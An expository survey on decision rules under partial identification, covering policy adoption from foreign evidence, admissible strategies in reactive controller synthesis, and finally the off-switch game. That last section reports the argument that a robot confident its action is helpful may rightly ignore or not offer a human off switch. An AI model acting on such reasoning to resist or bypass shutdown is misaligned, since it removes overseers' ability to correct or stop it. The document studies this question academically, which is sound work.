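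The book also calls the list of states a list of "known unknowns", and notes that decision theory assumes the decision-maker considers no others. A planner can defend the list by deriving it from data and weak assumptions, as in the vaccination problem. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* argues that weak assumptions can win wide agreement where strong ones cause disputes, but many researchers still prefer to report a single number. A planner who accepted a single prediction of p(v) could calculate the best vaccination rate exactly, and every other rate would appear dominated.

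## Adopting a policy on evidence from elsewhere: when nothing can be discarded

Manski's planner could discard some vaccination rates because the planner knew exactly how many people fell ill at one past rate. Governments more often have a noisy estimate from somewhere else, such as a trial in another country. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that dominance may then discard nothing, because every rule for turning the estimate into a decision can be admissible, including clearly unreasonable ones.

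### A road-safety law tested abroad

Suppose a government is deciding whether to adopt a road-safety law that one other country has tried. Let μ be the law's true effect in the trial country, in lives saved per million people per year, and let h be its true effect at home. Either effect could be negative, for instance if drivers respond by taking more risks. The trial produces an estimate Y, normally distributed around μ with standard error σ = 1. The government also assumes that μ and h differ by at most k = 2.

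A state is a pair of values for μ and h. Like the illness rates at untried vaccination rates, h is only partially identified, since it could be anywhere between μ − 2 and μ + 2. If k were zero, we could learn h exactly from unlimited data, and economists would call it *point-identified*. According to the survey *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), Manski was the first to distinguish these two kinds of policy decision, in 2000.

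The bound k has to come from outside the trial. Montiel Olea and colleagues derive it by assuming that a policy's effect changes by at most a fixed amount C for each unit of distance between countries on some measured scale. The bound is then C times the distance between the home country and the trial country.

A rule gives a probability of adopting the law for each possible estimate. Its *adoption rate* is the average of that probability over the estimates the trial might produce. The adoption rate depends on μ, which determines how likely each estimate is, but not on h. If keeping the current law has a value of 0, a rule's expected benefit is h times its adoption rate.

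Partial identification is *nontrivial* if there is a range of trial effects (formally, an open set) for which the effect at home could be either positive or negative. In the example, this range is every μ strictly between −2 and 2. The true μ doesn't have to be in this range, as long as the government's list of states includes the range.

### Adopting only after a bad result

A government following the rule "adopt if positive" adopts the law when the estimate is above zero. One following "adopt if negative" adopts it only when the trial suggests that the law increases deaths. The table gives each rule's expected benefit in four states.

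| Effect in trial country (μ) | Effect at home (h) | Adopt if positive | Adopt if negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.42 | −0.08 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.32 | −1.68 |

When μ is 1, "adopt if positive" leads to adoption 84% of the time and "adopt if negative" 16% of the time. Adopting more often is better if the law also saves lives at home and worse if it doesn't, so neither rule dominates the other.

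No other rule dominates "adopt if negative" either, because it is the only best rule under some priors. Suppose there is a 50% chance that μ = 1 and h = −1, and a 50% chance that μ = −1 and h = 1. A negative estimate is then evidence that the law works at home, so the government should adopt only after a negative estimate. If h instead had the same sign as μ in both cases, "adopt if positive" would be the only best rule. The two priors assign the same probabilities to μ but differ in how the two countries are related, which no amount of data from the trial country can test.

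### Why every rule is admissible

The theorem extends this result to all rules. To prove it, suppose that some rule e dominates a rule d, and choose any μ between −2 and 2. For that μ, the law might either save lives or cause deaths at home. If it saves lives, e can do at least as well as d only if e's adoption rate is at least as high as d's. If it causes deaths, e's adoption rate must be no higher than d's. The trial's estimates have the same distribution in both cases, so each rule's adoption rate is also the same in both. The adoption rates of e and d must therefore be equal.

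This is true for every μ between −2 and 2, so the difference e(Y) − d(Y) must average to zero under every normal distribution centred in that range. The normal model is *complete*, which means that only a function equal to zero almost everywhere can do this. For example, suppose e makes adoption more likely than d for estimates between 0 and 1, and less likely by the same amount for estimates between 1 and 2. The two changes cancel when μ = 1. When μ = 0.5, estimates between 0 and 1 are more common than estimates between 1 and 2, so the changes no longer cancel. A more complicated pattern of changes could cancel at several values of μ, but not throughout an interval. Up to a positive factor, the average difference is

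∫ [e(y) − d(y)] exp(−y²/2) exp(μy) dy.

This function of μ is a Laplace transform, so it can be zero throughout an interval only if the function it transforms is zero almost everywhere.

The rules e and d therefore agree on all estimates except a set with probability zero. They do equally well in every state, including states where μ is far outside the range from −2 to 2, so e doesn't dominate d after all.

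The same proof works when Y is a list of estimates from several countries. The theorem also applies to some decisions that don't involve other countries. Suppose researchers study a programme by inviting people at random. They learn how it affects people who join because of the invitation, but not how it would affect those who need a stronger incentive to join. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that every rule for deciding whether to expand such a programme is admissible, even one that expands it after a very negative estimate.

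### The contrast with point identification

If k is zero, the law has the same effect at home as in the trial country, and many rules can be discarded because they are dominated. A *threshold rule* adopts the law when the estimate is above a fixed cut-off, with always adopting and never adopting as extreme cases. Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin proved in 1956 that every other rule is dominated by some threshold rule. The dominating rule's cut-off is the one that gives the same adoption rate as the original rule when μ = 0. It has a higher adoption rate than the original for every positive μ and a lower one for every negative μ. For example, "adopt if positive" dominates both "adopt if negative" and tossing a fair coin, since all three have an adoption rate of 50% when μ = 0.

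Any positive k, however small, makes all these rules admissible again, because dominance ignores how much better or worse one rule is than another. If k = 0.01, "adopt if negative" is better than "adopt if positive" by at most about 0.00002 lives per million in any state, but it can be worse by an unlimited amount.

The same thing happens with extreme estimates. With k = 2, suppose a government following "adopt if negative" decides to adopt the law after estimates above 10 as well. If μ = 10, the change saves at least 4 lives per million on average. If μ = 1.9 and h = −0.1, the change does harm when the estimate exceeds 10. The probability of that is less than one in a quadrillion, but it still means that the new rule does not dominate the old one. A government willing to ignore such tiny probabilities could discard some absurd rules, but this wouldn't help much with estimates near zero,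 where the sign of h is really in doubt.

Montiel Olea and colleagues also interpret the theorem more optimistically, as showing that several unusual methods researchers have proposed for decisions of this kind are all at least admissible.

### Estimates with limited errors

The proof works only if the model of the data is *boundedly complete*, meaning that any bounded function of the data that averages to zero for every parameter value is zero almost everywhere. Many standard distributions satisfy this condition, but not all. Suppose k = 1 and the estimate's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. An estimate above 2 then proves that μ is above 1 and that h is positive. Always tossing a coin is therefore dominated by adopting the law after estimates above 2, rejecting it after estimates below −2 and tossing a coin in between.

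Montiel Olea and colleagues don't know whether bounded completeness is necessary. They note that their proof fails if the error is the sum of a normal error and a uniform one, however small the uniform part. The conclusion still holds in that case because normal noise makes a rule's adoption rate an analytic function of μ, and two analytic functions that agree throughout an interval agree everywhere. So even if e and d were different rules, they would do equally well in every state. In the coin-toss example, dominance works because the error has a strict limit, which few real trials can guarantee.

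### Maximin and minimax regret

A government using maximin would ignore the trial and never adopt the law. Never adopting always yields 0, while any rule with a positive adoption rate has a negative expected benefit when h is negative. The general result requires that the worst case under the current law can occur in a state where the new law would be no better. If both laws could turn out arbitrarily badly, all rules are typically equally good under maximin.

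Under minimax regret, the choice does depend on the trial. When μ = 0, h could be 2 or −2, and the estimate doesn't indicate which. A rule with an adoption rate of p then has a regret of 2(1 − p) if h = 2 and 2p if h = −2. Its largest regret is therefore at least 1, or k/2 in general, and it can be that low only if p is one half.

"Adopt if positive" adopts the law half the time when μ = 0, but its largest regret is above 1. If μ = −0.33, h could be as high as 1.67, and the government would reject the law 63% of the time, for a regret of 1.05. To keep regret from rising above k/2 on either side of μ = 0, the adoption rate at μ = 0 must increase by exactly 1/(2k) per unit of μ, which is 0.25 in the example. Under "adopt if positive", it increases by about 0.40.

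The two slopes are equal when k = σ√(π/2), or about 1.25 standard errors. If k is smaller, "adopt if positive" is the only rule that minimises the largest regret, so the government should act as if the law had the same effect in both countries. If k is larger, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, and any of them that makes adoption more likely as the estimate rises must randomise for some estimates. A government could replace the randomising with an irrelevant detail, such as whether the estimate's fourth decimal is even, but the effect would be the same.

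In 2012 Stoye found a rule that minimises the largest regret. In the example, the rule is to adopt the law with probability Φ(Y/1.24), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The probability of adoption is never exactly 0 or 1, so the rule randomises for every estimate.

### The least-randomising rule

Randomising could mean applying the law to a random share of the population or tossing a coin for the whole country. Either may be hard to defend, so Montiel Olea and colleagues look for a rule that randomises as rarely as possible. Under their rule, the government never adopts the law if the estimate is below −ρ and always adopts it if the estimate is above ρ. In between, the probability of adoption rises in a straight line. The cut-off ρ is the positive solution of

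ρ = k(1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)),

which gives the adoption rate the required slope at μ = 0. In the example ρ is about 1.88.

| Estimate | Adopt if positive | Stoye's 2012 rule | Least-randomising rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 66% | 63% |
| 1 | 100% | 79% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 89% | 90% |
| 2 | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The proof shows that no other rule randomises over a narrower range, but it covers only rules that minimise the largest regret, treat positive and negative estimates symmetrically, and change most steeply around zero.

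Randomising helps only slightly here, lowering the largest regret from 1.05 to 1. In an appendix to the June 2025 version of the paper, Montiel Olea and colleagues add a fixed penalty whenever the government adopts a policy only in part. By their formula, a penalty of more than about 0.05 lives per million would make "adopt if positive" better than the least-randomising rule in the road-safety example. Randomising helps much more when k is large compared with the standard error. With figures based on an actual study, where k is 18.75 and the standard error is 3.9, it lowers the largest regret from about 12.5 to 9.4.

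The two trial countries in that example are at distances of 7.5 and 7.9 from home, and their estimates have standard errors of 3.9 and 2.4. Awkwardly, Stoye's rule and the least-randomising rule both use only the estimate from the nearer country, although the other country is almost as similar and its estimate is considerably more precise.

Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, use the least-randomising rule to decide whether to raise the test score required by a Colombian programme that subsidises university study for poorer, high-scoring students. Data from students near the current cut-off suggest that raising it would lose about $6,400 for each student excluded, with a standard error of about $1,100. Students with higher scores might benefit less from the subsidy, so Qiu and Stoye assume a limit on how quickly its effect changes with the score. For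 an increase of 38 points, their strictest limit gives a k of about $4,100, and the rule keeps the current requirement. Their loosest limit gives a k of about $12,200, so raising the requirement could bring anything from a loss of $18,600 to a gain of $5,900. The rule then raises it with probability 24%. Qiu and Stoye admit that their choice of limits is ad hoc and that the application takes some "leaps of faith", such as treating the estimate as exactly normal.

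Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, show that the same formulas are approximately optimal in large samples without exact normality, provided that k and the standard error are of similar size. If the sample is so large that only k matters, they recommend treating the estimate as the truth. In the road-safety example, the government would then adopt the law with probability (Y + k)/(2k), or with probability 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives a number above 1. The least-randomising rule approaches this rule as the standard error shrinks.

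A government that can't agree on k can instead work out the largest k at which it should still adopt the law without hedging. With an estimate of 1 and a standard error of 1, that k is about 1.46. The government should therefore adopt the law without hedging even if the estimate allows for an effect at home as low as −0.46. This follows from minimising the largest regret, and someone who cares more about avoiding harm may not accept it.

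Other measures of regret lead to more hedging. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2023) minimises the largest average *squared* regret, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. The optimal rule always randomises, even when k = 0. In that case, an estimate one standard error above zero leads to adoption with probability 92%, and a positive k brings this probability closer to 50%.

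### Comparing rules by profiled regret

Although every rule is admissible, a modified dominance test can discard some of them. Take each possible value of μ, which is what unlimited trial data would reveal, and find a rule's largest regret over all the values of h compatible with it. Montiel Olea and colleagues call the result *profiled regret*. If a rule has an adoption rate of P when the trial effect is μ, its profiled regret for μ between −k and k is the larger of

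(k + μ)(1 − P) and (k − μ)P.

The first expression is the regret from not adopting the law when h is as high as possible, and the second is the regret from adopting it when h is as low as possible. Above k only the first applies, and below −k only the second. The table gives the results for the road-safety example, which are the same for negative values of μ.

| Rule | μ = 0 | μ = 0.3 | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 3 |
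|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt if negative | 1 | 1.42 | 2.52 | 3.91 | 4.99 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1 | 1.15 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Adopt if positive | 1 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Stoye's 2012 rule | 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Least-randomising rule | 1 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The least-randomising rule has lower profiled regret than "adopt if negative" and the coin toss at every value of μ except 0, where all the rules tie, so by this test it dominates both. It also dominates Stoye's rule here and for a wide range of other values of k and σ, though not all. But it doesn't dominate "adopt if positive", which has lower profiled regret when μ is 2 or 3. A government that expects either a large benefit or a large harm could still reasonably prefer that simpler rule.

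Profiled regret can discard rules because it combines states that ordinary dominance keeps separate. When μ = 1, for example, h could be 3 or −1. Ordinary dominance requires a rule to do at least as well as the rule it replaces in both cases. Profiled regret requires only that its worst case be no worse, so it can do worse if h = −1 as long as it does sufficiently better if h = 3. The government therefore has to measure its regrets in those two states on a common scale.

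It also has to be pessimistic about whatever the data can't reveal. For rules that use only the estimate of μ, choosing the one with the lowest average profiled regret under some prior for μ is equivalent to minimising the worst-case expected regret over a set of priors. The set contains every prior that agrees about μ, whatever it implies about h. Someone who firmly believes that the law has opposite effects in the two countries has a single prior from this set, and for that person "adopt if negative" is still the best rule. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, similarly combine a worst case over what the data can't determine with an average over what they can. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, also work with a set of priors and find that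 randomising can still be optimal for some data.

When a study measures several quantities, the analyst must also choose which to hold fixed. Montiel Olea and colleagues leave this choice to the analyst.

Finally, the verdicts depend on comparing regret instead of benefit. For a given μ, the lowest expected benefit of a rule in the road-safety example is (μ − 2) times its adoption rate. A government that compares rules by this figure faces the same problem as one that knows the effect at home is exactly μ − 2. Karlin and Rubin's result then applies, so every non-threshold rule is dominated by some threshold rule. Stoye's rule and the least-randomising rule, which minimise the largest regret, would both be inadmissible.

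## Software facing an unknown environment: doing as well as any alternative could

A government has to choose a road-safety law before it learns how the law will work in its own country. Software that steers a car can watch the traffic and respond to it, so it sometimes has a strategy that does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the traffic does.

*Reactive synthesis* is the automatic construction of such software. Engineers write a specification in a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually", and an algorithm searches for a strategy that meets it. It treats the problem as a game between the controller and its *environment*, which is everything the controller doesn't control. If no strategy meets the specification against every possible behaviour of the environment, standard algorithms report failure and return no strategy. This happens even in simple cases.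 *Admissibility Over Winning* (Muvvala and Lahijanian, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must move a box to a goal while a person in the same workspace can always interfere. The robot can't guarantee success, but its owners would still want it to try.

### Winning, dominant and admissible strategies

A *strategy* specifies what the controller does after each sequence of observations, so it is a policy in the sense used so far. The states are the ways the environment might behave, and a strategy either succeeds or fails in each state. Let W(s) be the set of states in which strategy s succeeds. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2023), in *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies*, compare three standards:

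- A strategy s is *winning* if W(s) contains every state.
- It is *dominant* if W(s) contains W(t) for every other strategy t, so that s fails only where every alternative would also have failed.
- It is *admissible* if no strategy t succeeds in all the states in W(s) and at least one more.

Every winning strategy is dominant, and every dominant strategy is admissible. If a winning strategy exists, all dominant strategies are winning. If a dominant strategy exists, all admissible strategies are dominant.

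A dominant strategy has the lowest risk in every state. Such strategies are less rare here than in most decision problems, because a strategy either succeeds or fails and the controller can react to what it observes. Werner Damm and Bernd Finkbeiner introduced this standard to reactive synthesis in 2011 under the name *remorse-free dominance*. Engineers who choose a dominant strategy have no reason to wish they had chosen another once they learn what the environment did.

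Terminology varies between papers. Aminof and colleagues call admissible strategies "best-effort", while Damm and Finkbeiner call a *specification* admissible if it has a dominant strategy.

### A junction with two cars

Suppose a controller must drive its car across a junction at one of two moments without hitting a second car. At each moment it sees whether the second car is in the junction and then decides whether to enter. Crossing takes one moment. The table shows when each strategy succeeds.

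| Strategy | Free at both moments | Free at the first only | Free at the second only | Free at neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter at the first free moment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enter at the first moment regardless | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Let the first moment pass, then enter if free | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Never enter | No | No | No | No |

No strategy is winning, because the second car might stop in the junction. But entering at the first free moment is dominant, because it fails only in the last column, where every strategy fails.

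In that last column, a dominant controller may do anything, including drive into the second car, because the specification treats a collision and a late crossing as the same failure. Damm and Finkbeiner avoid this problem in *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?* by ranking the objectives. If avoiding a collision comes first and crossing in time second, the controller has to stay out of a blocked junction, because staying out achieves the first objective and driving in achieves neither.

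The dominant strategy also depends on the sensor. If fog blinds the sensor and the controller must choose a moment in advance, entering at the first moment succeeds in the second column and entering at the second moment succeeds in the third, so both strategies are admissible and neither is dominant. There tends to be no dominant strategy when success depends on something the controller can't see or predict.

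The engineers' model of the world matters too. Damm and Finkbeiner describe a driver-assistance system that should above all keep the car safe, and should also avoid braking. It could never brake, always brake, or brake when a sensor warns of an obstacle. In a model without lanes, the obstacle might be in the other lane, so after a warning either braking or not braking could turn out to be a mistake. When the engineers add lanes to the model, a warning means that the obstacle is in the car's own lane, and braking on a warning becomes dominant. (A burst tyre can still cause a crash, but no strategy prevents that.)

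Damm and Finkbeiner call a model *optimal* if some strategy is dominant in it and stays dominant however the engineers refine the model. They also give an algorithm that checks whether a model is optimal, which helps in deciding when to stop adding detail. But refining a model only makes its predictions more precise, so if the model wrongly excludes some event, every refinement excludes it too.

### When these strategies exist

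Admissible strategies always exist when success is all or nothing and the specification is written in linear temporal logic, the standard language for this work. The proof assigns each history of events one of three values: *winning* if some strategy guarantees success from there on, *losing* if success is no longer possible, and *pending* otherwise. A strategy is admissible exactly when it achieves the best available value after every history it can reach.

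At the junction, the controller starts in a pending position. If the junction is free at the first moment, the position becomes winning, and the controller has to enter or guarantee success in some other way. If the second car is in the junction, the position stays pending, and entering would make it losing.

*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) constructs an admissible strategy by starting with any strategy, finding a history after which that strategy does worse than it could, and replacing its behaviour from that point on. Repeating this repair produces a sequence of strategies whose limit is admissible.

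Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin proved in *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021) that finding an admissible strategy is no harder in the worst case than ordinary synthesis. Both can take time doubly exponential in the length of the specification. Engineers can therefore search for an admissible strategy from the start, and if a winning or dominant strategy exists, the search will find one.

*Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (Basset, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2017) shows that admissible strategies also exist in games where players move simultaneously and may randomise. Which strategies are admissible in these games depends on what counts as success. Suppose a player has to match an opponent's choice between two options and can keep trying. Guessing at random eventually succeeds with probability 1 against any opponent, so it is better than always guessing the same option if probability 1 is enough.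 If success has to be certain, the fixed guess is better, because it is certain to succeed against an opponent who chooses that option, while random guesses could in principle miss forever.

Admissibility is harder to apply when outcomes have costs and rewards. For example, a car may wait for a gap in the traffic or give up and take a detour. Crossing is worth 2 at any time, the detour is worth 1, and waiting forever is worth 0. Each plan that sets a limit on waiting is dominated by the plan that waits one moment longer before giving up. Waiting forever dominates none of these plans, because a gap may never come. Every plan with a time limit is therefore inadmissible, yet no admissible plan dominates it. Wald's endless chain of improvements had the same defect. *Beyond admissibility* (Basset and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by comparing whole chains of strategies instead of single ones.

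### Choosing among admissible strategies

If no dominant strategy exists, the admissible ones can differ greatly, and *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) warns that some are overly optimistic. Suppose a detour always takes ten minutes, while the junction takes two if another driver gives way but leaves the car stuck forever if not. Trying the junction is admissible because no other option can take only two minutes, but only the detour is winning, meaning that it guarantees arrival. A winning strategy can also be inadmissible if travel time matters. A second detour that takes ten minutes on some days and fifteen on others also guarantees arrival, but the first detour dominates it. The paper therefore looks for strategies that are both admissible and winning.

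Muvvala and Lahijanian extend this idea to cases where no strategy guarantees success. Their robot guarantees that it will complete the task if it can, while still taking advantage of any help from the person. Otherwise it stays in positions from which the task is still possible. If it can't guarantee even that, it assumes that the person will not always take the worst possible action. Dominance doesn't imply this order of priorities, which is a judgement about what people want from robots.

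Another option is minimax regret. *To Explore or Not to Explore* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) considers a robot that knows a safe route and a possible short cut, which a wall may block. Checking the short cut saves 7 units of cost if it is open and wastes 2 if it is blocked. Minimising the worst-case cost leads the robot to take the safe route, but minimising the largest regret leads it to check the short cut, because it could regret checking by at most 2 and not checking by as much as 7. A planner with a prior would also check if it put the chance of an open short cut above 2/9.

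Engineers can also divide the task into several goals. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) arranges them in tiers and has the controller adopt a more ambitious goal as soon as a cooperative environment makes it enforceable. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) lets engineers give each goal a weight and maximises the total value achieved. The best controller then depends on the weights, as the release decision depended on the choice of losses, so people who disagree about the weights may want different controllers.

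### Combining controllers built separately

Designing all the interacting parts of a large system at once is hard. With two or more parts, no algorithm can determine for every specification and arrangement of parts whether there is a design that always meets the specification. *Automatic Compositional Synthesis of Distributed Systems* (Damm and Finkbeiner, 2014) instead looks for a dominant strategy for each part. One part can rarely guarantee that the whole system meets its specification, but it may still have a strategy that does as well as any alternative.

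A *safety* specification requires that something bad, such as a collision, never happens. Damm and Finkbeiner prove that if each part's strategy is dominant for a shared safety specification, the combined strategy is dominant for the whole system.

Suppose the proof's conclusion were false for two cars, so that their combined strategies led to a violation that another pair of strategies would have avoided. Their moves must have made the violation inevitable at some first moment. If a different move by car A alone would have kept success possible, A's strategy wasn't dominant. If not, B's move ruled out success whatever A did at that moment, although some other pair of moves would have allowed it. If A instead makes its move from that better pair and continues accordingly, B's strategy fails where an alternative would have succeeded, so B's strategy wasn't dominant.

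The result does not hold for *liveness* specifications, which require that something good eventually happens. Suppose the specification is that both cars eventually cross. For car A, "wait until B has crossed, then cross" is dominant by Damm and Finkbeiner's definition, because it fails only if B never crosses, and then nothing A does can satisfy the specification. The same strategy is dominant for B, but if both cars use it, neither ever crosses.

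Their definition compares strategies against fixed sequences of events, so it treats "B never crosses" as a state even if B is only waiting for A, much as the disarmament table treated "war" as a state. Aminof and colleagues instead use the environment's strategies as the states. If B's strategy is to cross only after A, then A fails by waiting and succeeds by going first. But B might instead cross only if A waits, so going first isn't dominant either, and the change removes the bad recommendation without supplying a good one.

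With a deadline, the specification becomes "both cars cross within two moments without colliding." This is a safety specification, so dominant strategies would combine. But if the cars must choose their moments without seeing each other's choice, neither has a dominant strategy, because each would have to predict what the other does.

Damm and Finkbeiner's own remedy is *bounded dominance*, which requires a strategy to make progress within a fixed number of steps whenever some alternative would have done so. Needless waiting then counts against a strategy, and the combination result holds for liveness too. However, this standard can reject a strategy that always works. Suppose a controller must eventually reply if a request ever arrives, and must never reply otherwise. Waiting for the request and replying at the next step always meets this requirement. But if the request arrives at the last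 step before the bound, this strategy replies one step late, while a controller that happened to reply at that step would have been on time.

In *Dependency-based Compositional Synthesis (Full Version)*, Finkbeiner and Passing (2020) build the parts one after another instead. In their example, a self-driving car has one unit for acceleration and another for gears. The acceleration unit has no dominant strategy by itself, because the gear unit might respond correctly at one time and not at another. The gear unit does have one, which is to respond correctly to every change of speed. Once the engineers have built the gear unit, the acceleration unit can rely on it and has a winning strategy.

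They prove that a design built successfully in this way meets the specification if any design does. Parts built at the same stage must share a safety specification, or at most one of them may affect the liveness requirements. The method also needs a suitable order for building the parts. No such order exists for two cars that each need to know the other's plan, so engineers would have to design their controllers together or add a right-of-way rule. In tests, a prototype clearly outperformed an existing synthesis tool on larger systems.

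In *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)* (2022), Finkbeiner and Passing return to building the parts independently and propose *delay-dominance*, which penalises needless waiting without setting a fixed bound. It rules out the strategies in which each car waits for the other. For many liveness specifications, combining delay-dominant strategies gives a delay-dominant system, provided that any failure of the combined system to be delay-dominant shows up after finitely many steps.

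### Supposing that others avoid dominated strategies

The environment often contains people or programs with their own aims, and engineers who know those aims can ignore self-defeating behaviour. In *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015) give each player an objective and look for an admissible strategy that achieves it against every admissible strategy of the other players. This shortens the threat model, the list of ways harm could occur.

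One of their examples is a scheduler that runs two tasks at the request of a device driver, a program that operates a piece of hardware. The scheduler may not run both tasks at once, and each task has a time limit. If the driver constantly requests both tasks, the scheduler can't keep up, so it has no winning strategy. But the driver's specification forbids it to repeat a request before the scheduler has run the task. Constantly requesting both tasks is therefore a dominated strategy for the driver, and the scheduler can meet its specification against every admissible driver strategy.

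An older approach requires the scheduler to succeed only if the driver meets its specification. The scheduler can satisfy this requirement by never running anything, because the driver then can't make the repeated requests needed to meet its own specification. Assume-admissible synthesis rules this out by requiring the scheduler to succeed against all admissible drivers.

Brenguier and colleagues prove that if every player uses a strategy of this kind, all of them achieve their objectives. The players don't have to coordinate, because any combination of such strategies works. If some players switch to other admissible strategies, the rest still achieve their objectives. Each player's strategy must be admissible as well as successful against the others' admissible strategies, because the other players' strategies are guaranteed to succeed only against admissible ones.

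Assume-admissible synthesis removes dominated strategies once. *Iterated elimination of dominated strategies* repeats the process, because removing one player's strategies can make another's dominated. Suppose the second driver at the foggy junction wants to be clear of it by the second moment. Blocking it at both moments or arriving late defeats that aim, so the first round removes both strategies. The junction is then certain to be free at the second moment but may be occupied at the first, so in the second round, entering at the second moment dominates entering at the first.

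Each round of removal needs a stronger assumption. The first round requires only that the second driver avoids dominated strategies. The second round requires the controller's designers to know this and to know the driver's aim. To predict the controlled car, a pedestrian would have to know what its designers believed about the driver. With weak dominance, the result can also depend on the order of removal, so analysts usually remove all dominated strategies in each round at once.

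### When the assumption about an attacker is wrong

A mistake about the second driver's aim can make the controller choose badly. In the fog, the controller enters at the second moment on the assumption that the other driver will have left by then. If that driver prefers to arrive late, the cars collide, although entering at the first moment would have been safe. Both choices were admissible against the full list of possible behaviours, and the controller chose the unsafe one because of the mistaken assumption.

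The same mistake does less damage when the sensor works. An attacker who wants to delay the controlled car will stop in the junction, which isn't self-defeating given that aim. Success is then no longer guaranteed, but entering at the first free moment is still dominant, so no other strategy would have done better.

Irrational behaviour doesn't always matter. It makes no difference, for example, when an attacker's only aim is to make the controller fail and every dominated attack is dominated by an admissible one, as is true in many classes of games. Any controller that a dominated attack can defeat can then also be defeated by an admissible attack, so a controller that withstands every admissible attack withstands every dominated one too. Assuming that the attacker is rational is therefore harmless, but it doesn't make the controller easier to design, because the controller still needs a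 winning strategy.

Assuming that the other player is rational helps only when that player aims to do something other than simply oppose the controller, as the device driver does. In those cases, irrationality can be dangerous. A car driver who panics and stops in the junction defeats both their own aim and the controller's. Muvvala and Lahijanian consider it unrealistic in robotics to assume that people are rational and have known objectives, so their method assumes neither.

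Engineers can rely less on the assumption by using it only for the less important objective. In the example, if the sensor works, a controller that enters the junction only when it is free avoids a collision whatever the second driver wants. The driver's aims and rationality then affect only whether the controller gets across in time.

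## Letting a person switch off an AI: a dominance argument and its conditions

The controller at the junction does as well as any alternative because it can look before it enters. A robot that can't tell whether an action would help or harm someone may benefit similarly from letting that person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to study when an AI system has an incentive to let people switch it off. The underlying worry is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off.

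### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is u. The robot's only aim is to benefit that person, but it doesn't know u. It can act at once, which yields u, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also wait, telling the person its plan and letting them either allow the action or switch the robot off. If the person knows u and chooses rationally, they allow the action when u is positive and switch the robot off when u is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of u and 0.

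Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is helpful and −40 if it is harmful.

| | Helpful (u = 10) | Harmful (u = −40) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −40 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 |

Waiting weakly dominates both acting and switching off. If the action is helpful, waiting does as well as acting and better than switching off. If it is harmful, waiting does as well as switching off and better than acting. The person has the same role as the alarm in the release decision, except that the person never makes a mistake.

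If q is the probability of harm, waiting has an expected value 40q higher than acting and 10(1 − q) higher than switching off. At q = 0.01, a robot that is 99% sure it is right still gains 0.4 by waiting instead of acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of u. They compare this with the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers expected utility.

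The argument depends on how the person responds. As with nuclear disarmament, we can include the possible responses in the states. This gives four states, since the action may be helpful or harmful and the person may allow or stop it. If the person stops a helpful action, waiting yields 0 and acting yields 10, so waiting doesn't dominate. If we assume that the person is rational and knows u, we can rule out this state and the one where they allow a harmful action.

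### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability 0.1, whatever the value of u. Waiting then yields 9 on average if the action is helpful and −4 if it is harmful. Even a small error rate therefore ends the dominance, because acting is better than waiting when the action is helpful, and switching off is better than waiting when it is harmful.

Waiting is still admissible. A robot that randomised between acting and switching off would have to act with probability at least 0.9 to match the payoff of 9 from waiting, and would then lose at least 36 in the harmful state. The robot can do as well in both states by randomising as it does by waiting only if the person errs at least half the time.

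Whether waiting is the best choice now depends on the probability of harm. Switching off always yields 0, and the other options have the following expected values.

| Probability of harm | Act | Wait (person errs 10% of the time) | Waiting is best if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 8.87 | 3.9% |
| 5% | 7.5 | 8.35 | 17% |
| 20% | 0 | 6.4 | 50% |
| 50% | −15 | 2.5 | 20% |
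| 80% | −30 | −1.4 | 5.9% |

To get the last column for any set of values, let G be the expected gain from helpful actions and L the expected loss from harmful ones, each weighted by its probability. Acting yields G − L, and waiting with an error rate of ε yields (1 − ε)G − εL. Waiting is best when ε is below min(G, L)/(G + L). If a robot is nearly certain that an action is helpful, L is small, so it should wait only if the person rarely makes mistakes. If it is completely certain, it should not ask if there is any chance that the person would stop the action.

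A confident robot may be right to ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident robot making the same calculation would overrule a competent adult.

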